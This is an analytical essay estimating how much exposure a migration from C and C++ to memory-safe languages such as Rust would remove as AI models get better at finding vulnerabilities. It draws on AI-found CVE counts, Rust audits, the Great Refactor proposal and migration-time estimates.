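If suppliers replaced every line of C and C++ in a product with code in a memory-safe language, the product would still have flaws unrelated to memory, such as missing password checks. The 70% figure suggests that the change would remove most flaws, but it is based on flaws that people found before they began using AI to search. Anthropic's disclosure page now lists enough AI-found flaws to test whether the figure holds for them too.

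### Counting the public entries by type

By November 2, 2026, the flaws found by Anthropic's models had 230 CVE numbers, and 95 of the corresponding records were public. Anthropic labels each one by flaw type.

| Type of flaw | Entries |
|---|---|
| Writing outside a block of memory | 45 |
| Reading outside a block of memory | 5 |
| Use-after-free | 15 |
| Other probable memory errors | 3 |
| Certificates, signatures and encryption | 9 |
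| Injected commands, code or queries | 6 |
| Logins and permissions | 5 |
| File paths, links, web requests and filters | 5 |
| Endless loops or recursion | 2 |

The first four rows add up to 68 memory errors, or 72%. The three less certain ones are two arithmetic errors in the virus scanner ClamAV, which probably lead to bad memory accesses, and an overflow in LibreOffice that Anthropic files under "other".

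The match with the familiar 70% is partly a coincidence, because the list mixes programs that need migration with programs that don't. Fifteen entries are for programs in languages that are already memory-safe, such as PHP, JavaScript, Java and Go, and none of these is a memory error. Two more entries are memory errors that appear to be in the Rust code of Firecracker, which runs virtual machines, and Suricata, which watches networks for attacks. The remaining 78 entries are for C and C++ code, and 66 of them (85%) are memory errors. If the three uncertain cases aren't counted as memory errors, the share is 81%.

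Even 81% is probably too high, because Carlini and colleagues looked for memory errors, which a sanitizer can confirm automatically. Nobody has measured how much this skewed the results. The 78 entries consist of 66 memory errors and 12 other flaws. If the search was twice as likely to find a given memory error as a given flaw of another kind, the code had 24 other flaws for every 66 memory errors, and the true share of memory errors is 73%. If it was four times as likely, the share is 58%.

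The sample is also small and uneven. Four projects (wolfSSL, FreeRDP, LibreOffice and Wireshark) account for 44 of the 95 entries. The encryption library wolfSSL has seven of the 12 other flaws in C and C++ code, as one might expect of a program whose main job is to check certificates and signatures. One of the seven, rated critical, let an attacker forge a certificate for any server, and an exact translation into Rust would have kept that flaw.

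### Two Linux maintainers on what Rust would catch

At a conference in Mumbai in June 2026, two leading Linux developers gave very different impressions of Rust's value. Greg Kroah-Hartman estimated that Rust would have caught about 80% of the kernel's past CVEs, according to Slashdot. The kernel gets about 13 CVEs a day, and he described most of them as trivial mistakes with pointers, locks and cleanup code. The other 20% are logic errors, which he would rather spend his time on.

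He broke down his 80% figure in a May talk, covered in It's FOSS's *Rust Could Eliminate 80% of Linux Kernel CVEs!* (2026). He estimated that about 60% of kernel bugs come from ignoring an error result or forgetting to release a lock, and Rust already catches both at compile time. Reaching 80% depends on a proposed feature that marks data from users' programs or from hardware as untrusted and stops the kernel from using it until code has validated it. In May the feature was not yet in the kernel and still needed changes to the Rust compiler. The 80% is therefore not a count of memory-safety flaws, and some of the benefit he describes is specific to Rust and might not come from a migration to Java or Go.

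Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, was less impressed with Rust. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on Rust, C, Bugs, and AI Patch-Checking Tools* quotes him as saying that it "fixes a few easy bugs that you can make in C" but doesn't prevent logic errors. He added that some of the kernel's most prominent recent bugs were logic errors, and that Rust's guarantees end wherever Rust code interacts with C.

Kroah-Hartman and Torvalds disagree less than it seems. Kroah-Hartman was counting every CVE, while Torvalds had a few prominent bugs in mind, and both accept that logic errors would remain. Torvalds's warning about C matters a great deal for a half-finished migration but much less for a finished one. Kroah-Hartman's figure is more useful for estimating the share of exposure removed because he has reviewed the whole range of kernel CVEs, though he is also one of Rust's strongest supporters.

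The kernel's own Rust code got its first CVE in December 2025. In a message reprinted by LWN (2025), Kroah-Hartman stressed that the flaw could only cause a crash, and that the kernel's C code got 159 new CVEs the same day. These counts make Rust look better than they should, because the kernel had hundreds of times as much C. Rust had more CVEs per line that day, but one flaw is far too few to estimate a rate.

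### What is left in programs written in Rust

Ubuntu's new utilities are the best-studied example of what remains after a rewrite. Canonical hired the security firm Zellic to audit them in two rounds between December 2025 and March 2026 (Ubuntu, *An update on rust-coreutils*). Zellic found 73 problems in the first round and 40 in the second. Seven of the first 73 were critical and 11 were high-severity (Coopersmith, 2026, *Security audit of rust-coreutils*). Of all 113 problems, 44 received CVE numbers (Funk, 2026, *uutils coreutils CVEs*), and none of those 44 was a memory-safety flaw.

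The CVEs that worried Canonical most were race conditions, the file-swapping bugs that delayed the Rust versions of cp, mv and rm. Rust's rules cover memory inside one program, so they don't help when another program changes a file on disk. Debian's list of these CVEs also includes one in a tool that mishandled security labels. Arthur points out in *What 44 CVEs Tell You About Rust's Safety Boundary* that the borrow checker, the part of the compiler that enforces Rust's ownership rules, caught none of the 44.

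The rewrite probably introduced some of these flaws, since Canonical evidently trusted the C versions of cp, mv and rm more in this respect. It may even have made the utilities less safe for a while, because they had little to gain from memory safety. The project's developers have since fixed most of the problems.

AI can also search Rust code cheaply. *rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026) reports 63 confirmed flaws from an AI-assisted search of Rust packages and larger programs that use them, including two in Chromium's Rust image code and six in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. By August, maintainers had fixed or otherwise settled 33 of the reports. The flaws included crashes and slowdowns that hostile input could trigger, ordinary logic errors, and cases where a miscalculated number reached unsafe code. The post gives no count for each type, so readers can't tell how common memory errors were.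 It also describes a familiar delay, in which a fix in a package three layers down helps nobody until the packages above it adopt the new version.

Of the 68 memory errors on Anthropic's list, 50 are reads or writes outside a block of memory. In a faithful Rust translation, many of these would have become crashes that an attacker could trigger repeatedly. Such crashes matter for infrastructure, where a stopped controller can be a serious fault.

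A flaw in Rust code can also give an attacker control without any memory error. Anthropic's models found such a flaw in gitoxide, a version of Git written in Rust. Updating part of a malicious project could run the attacker's code.

### Flaws in Rust's library and compiler

A flaw in Rust's standard library or compiler is more serious, because every Rust program depends on both for its memory safety. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes a project to prove mathematically that the library's unsafe code is correct. The project still faces open problems, including how to verify code that runs several tasks at once.

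Bae traced the flaws that Microsoft's AI scanner found in the library to three kinds of mistaken assumption. The first, in some of the unsafe code, was that other code would never "panic", Rust's term for stopping on an error. If a panic interrupts a function while it is moving data, for example, the cleanup may free the same memory twice. The second was that a function supplied by the library's user, such as one that reports how many items to expect, would work correctly. The third was that the operating system would behave as documented.

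By Rust's standard, its library is at fault if any program without unsafe code could cause a memory error through it, even if nobody has written such a program. A C library may require its callers to pass the right lengths, and a caller who gets one wrong is to blame. A memory-safety flaw in Rust's library can therefore be much further from a real attack than a flaw of the same name in C.

The Rust compiler can also have soundness bugs, which make it accept code that breaks Rust's own safety rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) included one in December 2026. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program with no unsafe code that triggers it. The program takes a reference to an item in a two-dimensional array and, while still working out the item's position, frees the inner array. The compiler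 doesn't connect the two steps, so the reference points to freed memory. The bug dates from April 2019 and was still open on December 3, as were about 178 similar ones.

Outside attackers can't easily use such a bug. They control the data a program reads but not its source code, so they would need a program whose author happened to write this odd pattern. The bug is more useful to a dishonest contributor, because a reviewer who reads only the unsafe blocks would miss it.

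These findings narrow Rust's guarantee but don't cancel it. In a C program, almost any line that handles memory could contain a memory error. In a Rust program, the cause of such an error has to be in an unsafe block, the library, the compiler or attached C code, which leaves much less to check. Fixing a library function also fixes every program that uses it, once developers rebuild the programs and users install the new versions. Google's figures for Android, where Rust had hundreds of times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than C and C++, suggest that careful Rust code avoids more than 99% of such flaws. A hasty AI translation full of unsafe blocks might avoid only 90%, but that number is a guess.

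### Would attackers turn to other flaws?

Flaws other than memory errors already account for a quarter to a third of the zero-days in the counts that CISA and Google cite. Many more have probably stayed hidden, because no sanitizer can reveal them.

AI models are quickly getting better at finding logic bugs. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on 21 old logic bugs in four open-source libraries. The models received the source code from before each fix, and a bug counted as found if the model produced an input that the fixed and unfixed versions handled differently. Reading the code without hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 five and Claude Mythos 5.2 15.

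A slightly older model, Claude Mythos 5, found 11 this way. When the researchers told it which rule the program was supposed to follow, it found 20, so working out what the programmer intended was most of the difficulty. Fuzzing with the model's help found none without the hint and one with it.

Some of the bugs may have been in the models' training data, and a bug that changes a program's output isn't necessarily a vulnerability. But Anthropic's researchers also used these methods to find new flaws, including one in macOS that let an attacker gain extra privileges. Faisal says they found more than 100 in the part of the Linux kernel that checks whether small programs supplied by users are safe to run. A Rust version with the same errors in its checks would approve the same dangerous programs.

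Removing memory errors prevents a smaller share of break-ins when attackers are better at exploiting the flaws that remain. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, eight of them memory errors, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding and exploiting each one. The attacker has a 65% chance of getting in, and removing the eight memory errors cuts that to 19%. If better AI raises the chance per flaw to 50%, the attacker almost always gets in before the migration and still gets in 75% of the time after it. The migration removes 80% of the flaws in both cases, but it prevents 71% of the break-ins in the first and only 25% in the second.

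This example somewhat understates the benefit of migration, because it treats all flaws as equally useful to attackers. Memory errors in C and C++ often give full control of a machine, while many logic errors expose only some data or one function. Maintainers who no longer have to fix memory errors would also have more time for the two flaws that remain.

### A range for the share removed

A rough estimate of the exposure a finished migration would remove is the share of flaws that are memory errors, multiplied by the share of those errors that the new language prevents. The lowest memory share below comes from Anthropic's list after a strong correction for how the researchers searched, and the highest comes from the same list without that correction.

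| Case | Memory errors among flaws in C and C++ | Prevented after migration | All flaws removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 58% | 90% | 52% |
| Middle | 73% | 95% | 69% |
| High | 85% | 99% | 84% |

For now, a finished migration would remove about 50% to 85% of the flaws that AI can find in C and C++ code, and 70% is a reasonable working estimate. That share will probably fall as AI gets better at finding logic errors, since memory errors will then make up less of what it finds. Mistakes made during the rewrite, like those in Ubuntu's utilities, would also reduce the benefit until maintainers fixed them.

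## Can any plausible migration schedule finish in time?

A finished migration would remove about 70% of the flaws that AI can find in C and C++ code, but the flaws remain until developers finish rewriting the code and users install the new version. Two published migration targets have a date, and it is 2030 for both.

### The Great Refactor

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed the Great Refactor in August 2025. Under the plan, a new nonprofit would spend three to five years using AI to translate widely used open-source libraries into Rust and helping maintainers and users adopt the new versions. IFP wants to translate 100 million lines before 2030 for about $100 million, or $1 a line. The US government would pay $50 million to $75 million of this, and technology companies would contribute 30% to 40%.

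About $70 million of the budget is for a staff of 43. Another $5 million is for AI models, or 5 cents a line. The AI-made copy of curl cost about the same per line. Bun's rewrite cost 31 cents a line, and at that rate the models would cost $31 million.

Checking the translations is a bigger problem. The budget includes 15 Rust engineers to do it. At 200 lines of Rust an hour, they could read the translations of 7 million to 11 million lines of C in five years, about a tenth of the target. Hiring enough reviewers to read everything would cost $130 million to $220 million in salaries. The plan therefore works only if software checks most of the new code. IFP proposes an automatic "validation engine", with experts as a final check, but nobody has yet shown that such a system works on programs of this size without excellent tests.

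The deadline is also getting harder to meet. Starting in January 2027 would leave three years, so the staff would have to replace at least 33 million lines a year instead of the 20 million that the five-year budget implies.

### Would it save $2 billion?

IFP estimates that securing the 100 million lines would save about $2 billion. It assumes that a flaw costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average. Avoiding one memory-safety flaw therefore saves $27,000, which is the $3,000 repair plus 0.5% of $4.8 million.

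IFP doesn't say how many flaws it expects to avoid, but the total implies about 74,000, or 740 per million lines. That is close to Google's historical figure of 1,000 per million lines for Android, which includes flaws that Google fixed long ago. If the libraries have only 2 to 4.5 flaws per million lines, as the half-life argument implies for Android, the savings fall to $5 million to $12 million, far less than the project would cost.

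The project breaks even at 37 memory-safety flaws per million lines. Curl exceeds that level, since the 14 memory-safety flaws Stenberg counted in it for 2026 come to 76 per million lines in less than a year. If all 100 million lines had flaws at curl's rate, avoiding one such year of them would save about $200 million. That would justify the project, but the saving is a tenth of IFP's estimate.

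The worst flaws, however, cost far more than the average of $4.8 million per exploited flaw. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL that leaked secret keys from servers, cost at least $500 million by the estimate IFP cites. Preventing one more Heartbleed would pay for the Great Refactor five times over. The case for the project therefore depends more on preventing a few disasters than on the number of flaws it prevents.

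### What has happened since

Nobody appears to have funded the Great Refactor. IFP still says on its web page that this and its other proposed projects "need people to build them", and daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum article lists finding the $100 million among the project's challenges.

Existing efforts are much smaller. DARPA gave a team from four universities $5 million for its C-to-Rust program, according to *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025). The money pays for research into translation tools, not for replacing libraries in use.

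Prossimo, a nonprofit project that supports memory-safe replacements for important programs, has made more progress on adoption. *Four Years of Momentum* reports that Prossimo's version of sudo, which lets users run commands as an administrator, became the default in Ubuntu in late 2025. Its software for looking up internet addresses was due to enter service at Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites, by mid-2026. Prossimo was still building these tools in 2023, so even for a handful of programs, moving from development to wide use took two to three years.

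### A million lines per engineer per month

Galen Hunt stated his goal of removing every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030 in a job advertisement on December 20, 2025. He wanted an engineer to help build tools that map a large program and then use AI agents to change it. The target was one million lines per engineer per month.

Hunt added in a correction four days later that Rust was not necessarily the final choice of language, and Microsoft told Windows Latest (2025) that it had no plan to eliminate C and C++ by 2030. The 2030 date is therefore one engineer's goal rather than a company schedule.

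*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* gives a loosely sourced figure of a billion lines of C and C++ at Microsoft. If that is right, 21 engineers working at Hunt's pace of a million lines a month each could translate all of it in four years. But each would produce about 100 lines per working minute, too many to read. Reading all the code in the same four years would take about 1,560 reviewers, at a cost of about $1.25 billion. Microsoft could afford that, but it might struggle to find that many people who know Rust well.

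Wolfgang Grieskamp, a former Google and Facebook engineer quoted by the technology news site The Stack, says that converting C++ directly produces Rust that is either slow or unsafe, because Rust programs need a design based on which part of the program owns each piece of data. Bun's rewrite partly answers him by showing that a direct translation doesn't have to be mostly unsafe. Before translating anything, its agents traced how long each piece of data had to last. Anthropic says that about 4% of the resulting Rust is in unsafe blocks, the same share as in Android's Rust. Bun's developers still have cleaning up to do.

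*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* points out that before replacing any code in an old system, its owner has to separate the components, learn what each is supposed to do, write tests, and arrange to run the old and new versions side by side. Microsoft has probably done much of this already, but a small maker of pump controllers may not have started.

### A formula for the finish date

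The time a migration takes can be estimated with a short formula:

T = S / (r − g) + d

- S is the amount of memory-unsafe code to replace.
- r is the number of those lines that developers replace each year, counting only replacements that the owners accept.
- g is the number of new memory-unsafe lines that people add each year.
- d is the delay between the end of the rewriting and the time users have installed the result.

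If r is no larger than g, the work never ends.

Microsoft's conversion of DirectWriteCore to Rust gives a starting point for r. Two developers did the work, according to Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, quoted in The Stack. If one line of Rust replaces one line of C++, they converted 308,000 lines a year. At that pace, 100 million lines would take about 325 team-years, or five years for 65 two-person teams.

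This assumes that nobody adds any C or C++ in the meantime. If people add 2 million lines a year, the 65 teams need 5.6 years. If they add 7 million, about the growth rate of the Linux kernel, the teams need 7.7 years. If they add 20 million, the teams never finish.

Even the starting pace is optimistic. It works out to about 700 lines per developer per working day, and Russinovich said the code compiled and ran after six months but did not say it was ready for customers.

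### Three scopes and three rates

The estimates below cover three bodies of code. All C and C++, including private and embedded code, comes to roughly 10 billion lines, and widely shared open-source libraries come to 100 million. The third body is the most exposed code, meaning the parsers and network programs that read data from untrusted sources. Nobody has counted it, so the estimates use 10 million lines, which is a tenth of the shared libraries and 54 times the size of curl.

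Debian's C and C++ code grew by nearly 2% a year between its last two versions, so we set g at 2% of each total, or 200 million, 2 million and 200,000 lines a year.

The three rates are also round numbers:

- **Observed: 1 million lines a year.** This equals about three DirectWriteCore teams working all year. It is a generous guess at how much C and C++ the whole industry replaces today, since most new Rust is added beside old code.
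- **AI-assisted: 10 million lines a year.** AI made well-tested rewrites about ten times as fast. This is also about what 100 reviewers could approve if they read every line. Anthropic says that its developers migrated ten code packages in a month, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of lines. At 100,000 lines each, that would be 12 million a year, but Anthropic was changing its own code and needed nobody else's consent.
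- **Funded national effort: 20 million lines a year.** This is the pace in the Great Refactor's budget.

The short installation delay is one year, which suits servers and browsers whose owners update them regularly. The long delay is seven years, the typical life of an embedded device, because some equipment gets new software only when somebody replaces it.

The table below shows the results if work starts in January 2027 and the whole effort goes to one body of code. The last column compares them with the end of 2027, the latest estimate for when anyone who can rent enough computers will be able to write exploits as well as the best AI model of April 2026.

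| Code to replace | Rate | Years of rewriting | Finish, short delay | Finish, long delay | Years after the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All C and C++ | Any of the three | Never ends | – | – | – |
| Shared libraries | Observed | Never ends | – | – | – |
| Shared libraries | AI-assisted | 12.5 | Mid-2040 | Mid-2046 | 12.5 to 18.5 |
| Shared libraries | National effort | 5.6 | Mid-2033 | Mid-2039 | 5.6 to 11.6 |
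| Most exposed code | Observed | 12.5 | Mid-2040 | Mid-2046 | 12.5 to 18.5 |
| Most exposed code | AI-assisted | 1.0 | Early 2029 | Early 2035 | 1 to 7 |
| Most exposed code | National effort | 0.5 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2034 | 0.5 to 6.5 |

No plausible migration schedule finishes before the end of 2027. That is the deadline most favorable to defenders, because attackers can already afford to look for flaws. At the rates from DARPA's competition, one search of the most exposed code would cost between $66,000 and $370,000.

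The 2028 and 2029 dates are probably too early because the formula treats the exposed code as a single codebase. The code belongs to dozens of projects, each with its own maintainers to persuade and tests to prepare. Prossimo's record suggests adding a year or two.

Migration is still useful even if it misses these dates. Each rewritten parser reduces exposure as soon as users install it, and the old one could otherwise stay in service for decades.

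### Which input matters most

The amount of code matters most, because it varies a thousandfold in the table, while the rate varies twentyfold and the delay sevenfold. It is also the easiest input to choose. For the shared libraries, halving the amount of code cuts the national effort's rewriting time from 5.6 years to 2.6. Doubling the rate has the same effect.

When there is little code to rewrite, the delay in installing it matters most. With AI assistance, the most exposed code takes about a year to rewrite and up to seven more to reach every device. Faster translation could save at most one of those eight years.

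New C and C++ matters mainly when r and g are close. Stopping all new C in the shared libraries would shorten the national effort by only about seven months. Stopping all new C and C++ everywhere would let a full migration finish in 500 years instead of never. But AI could raise g as well as r. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, Jack Cable said GitHub was seeing 14 times as much new code as in 2025 (transcript in Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Cable helped lead CISA's campaign for safer software design and now runs a company that secures AI-written code. If new C in the shared libraries grew 14-fold, people would add 28 million lines a year and the national effort would never catch up. This is an extreme case, since much of the growth is surely in other languages, but it shows why rules against new C are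 worth having even though they don't fix existing code.

The table's most doubtful assumption is that r stays constant while AI improves. If r instead starts at 10 million lines a year in 2027 and doubles every year, rewriting the shared libraries would take three and a half years instead of 12.5, and all C and C++ code would be rewritten by early 2037. By then, developers would have to accept about 10 billion lines a year. People could not read even a small part of that, so this schedule requires owners to trust AI tests and AI reviewers almost completely. Owners may well trust them for a web service long before they trust them for a protective relay.

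To replace all C and C++ in ten years, developers would have to rewrite 1.2 billion lines a year, or 60 projects the size of the Great Refactor. At $1 a line, that is $1.2 billion a year, which governments and large companies could pay. But money alone would not be enough, because thousands of private owners would also have to cooperate, and some of the source code is lost.

### Taking the riskiest code first

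Because the amount of code matters so much, a sensible plan starts with the code that attackers are most likely to exploit. Suppose, for illustration, that the most exposed tenth of the shared libraries contains 60% of the flaws an outsider can reach; nobody has measured the real share. By migrating that tenth first, the national effort could remove those flaws in about six months, compared with about 3.3 years to remove as many if it chose libraries at random.

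Microsoft already works roughly in this order. Russinovich said the company chose DirectWriteCore because reading fonts had caused many vulnerabilities since the start of Windows. It then turned to the part of the Windows kernel that handles windows and graphics, which he called a source of "pretty much non-stop kernel vulnerabilities". Google has moved some Android firmware to Rust for a similar reason. Vander Stoep notes that firmware has high privileges and that many of the usual protections don't work there.

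Maintainers could use AI file ratings, like those Mythos Preview made in Anthropic's tests, to decide what to rewrite first. Code that reads raw data from the internet might get the top rating. Attackers can use such ratings too, and will probably search the top-rated files first, so delays in rewriting those files are the most harmful.

IFP also wants to begin with parsers, network code and system utilities. It looks for libraries that many programs need, that have few maintainers, and that have enough tests to check a translation. The last two conditions will often conflict, because a project with one volunteer is unlikely to have thorough tests. Somebody would have to write the tests first, though AI could help.

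A second difficulty is that rewriting a program does not protect devices whose makers have stopped issuing updates. Dnsmasq, one of IFP's examples, handles address lookups in many home routers and other connected devices. It had one main maintainer in 2017, when researchers found several buffer overflows in it. It is a good candidate for a rewrite because it is small, exposed and understaffed. In the table, dnsmasq on routers that no longer get updates belongs under the long delay, however quickly somebody rewrites it.

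Many companies will choose what to rewrite based on convenience rather than risk. Bloomberg's *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (2025) quotes the security researcher Daniel Aranki's advice to rewrite parts of a program while maintaining it. This takes little extra work, and it reaches recently changed code, where new flaws are most common. But a 20-year-old parser that nobody changes would never be rewritten, and AI vulnerability search has now made such code worth attacking.

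### Patch or rewrite with the next dollar?

Finding a flaw in well-tested code costs about $5,000, and IFP estimates that fixing it costs about $3,000, so patching costs about $8,000 per flaw. At $1 a line, a rewrite costs no more than patching only if the code has at least 125 memory-safety flaws per million lines. If people read every line of the translation, the rewrite costs more, and the break-even number of flaws is higher.

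The AI translation of curl cost $8,600, but having people read all 340,000 lines would cost about $425,000. Finding and patching curl's 14 memory-safety flaws of 2026 would cost about $112,000 at the average price per flaw. If curl kept producing such flaws at the same rate, the rewrite would pay for itself after almost four years, not counting the cost of keeping up with the original.

Curl would also still need patches after the rewrite, because only 17% of its recent flaws are memory errors. The case for rewriting would be much stronger for a library where that share was 70%.

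Cable makes the opposite case. He told the hearing, "We won't be able to patch our way out of this," and noted that maintainers had by then fixed 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (Cable, 2026) compares spending millions on repeated searches and patches with paying once to rewrite a critical library. The rewrite also prevents flaws that only a future model could find, so it keeps its value as attackers improve.

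He also told the hearing that AI can now do security rewrites in weeks for thousands of dollars, when they used to take years and cost millions. The curl copy supports this claim for drafting the code, but not for reviewing and adopting it. His company would also gain from more AI-written code. The low patch rate is a weaker argument than it seems, because it has since doubled to 12% and because the main shortage is maintainers' time, which a rewrite also uses.

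For the next two or three years, patching probably removes more exposure per dollar in most code, because it fixes flaws that attackers can find now and takes effect sooner. Rewriting is the better investment for exposed code that keeps producing memory errors and that its owners expect to run for another decade. Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?* describes one interim measure, adding automatic bounds checks to Google's existing C++. Sandboxes are another, since they can limit what an attacker gains from a flaw.

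### Who gains in the long run?

Carlini and colleagues expect powerful AI models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because developers will use AI to remove flaws before they release new code. They compare AI search with fuzzing, which people feared would help attackers find flaws faster when it came into wide use. It did, but fuzzing is now a standard part of defense. They add that attackers could have the advantage in the short term and that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless".

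Google's forecast is similar. Sandra Joyce, who leads its threat intelligence group, told the hearing that attackers "may have the initiative in the short term" and could find and exploit flaws on a large scale. In its written testimony, Google expects attackers to use AI to search for new flaws while defenders use it to strengthen existing software. Neither company says when the transition will end, and both sell AI to defenders, which is a reason for some caution about their long-run optimism.

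The comparison with fuzzing is sound for software that developers actively maintain and users update. But fuzzing took some skill to use, while engineers with no security training have obtained working exploits from an AI model overnight. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warned at the hearing that small water, health care and local government operators may have become worth attacking.

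The forecast also depends on new code replacing old code. That can happen in weeks on a cloud service, but a controller that a water utility installs in 2026 may still be running the same code in 2033.
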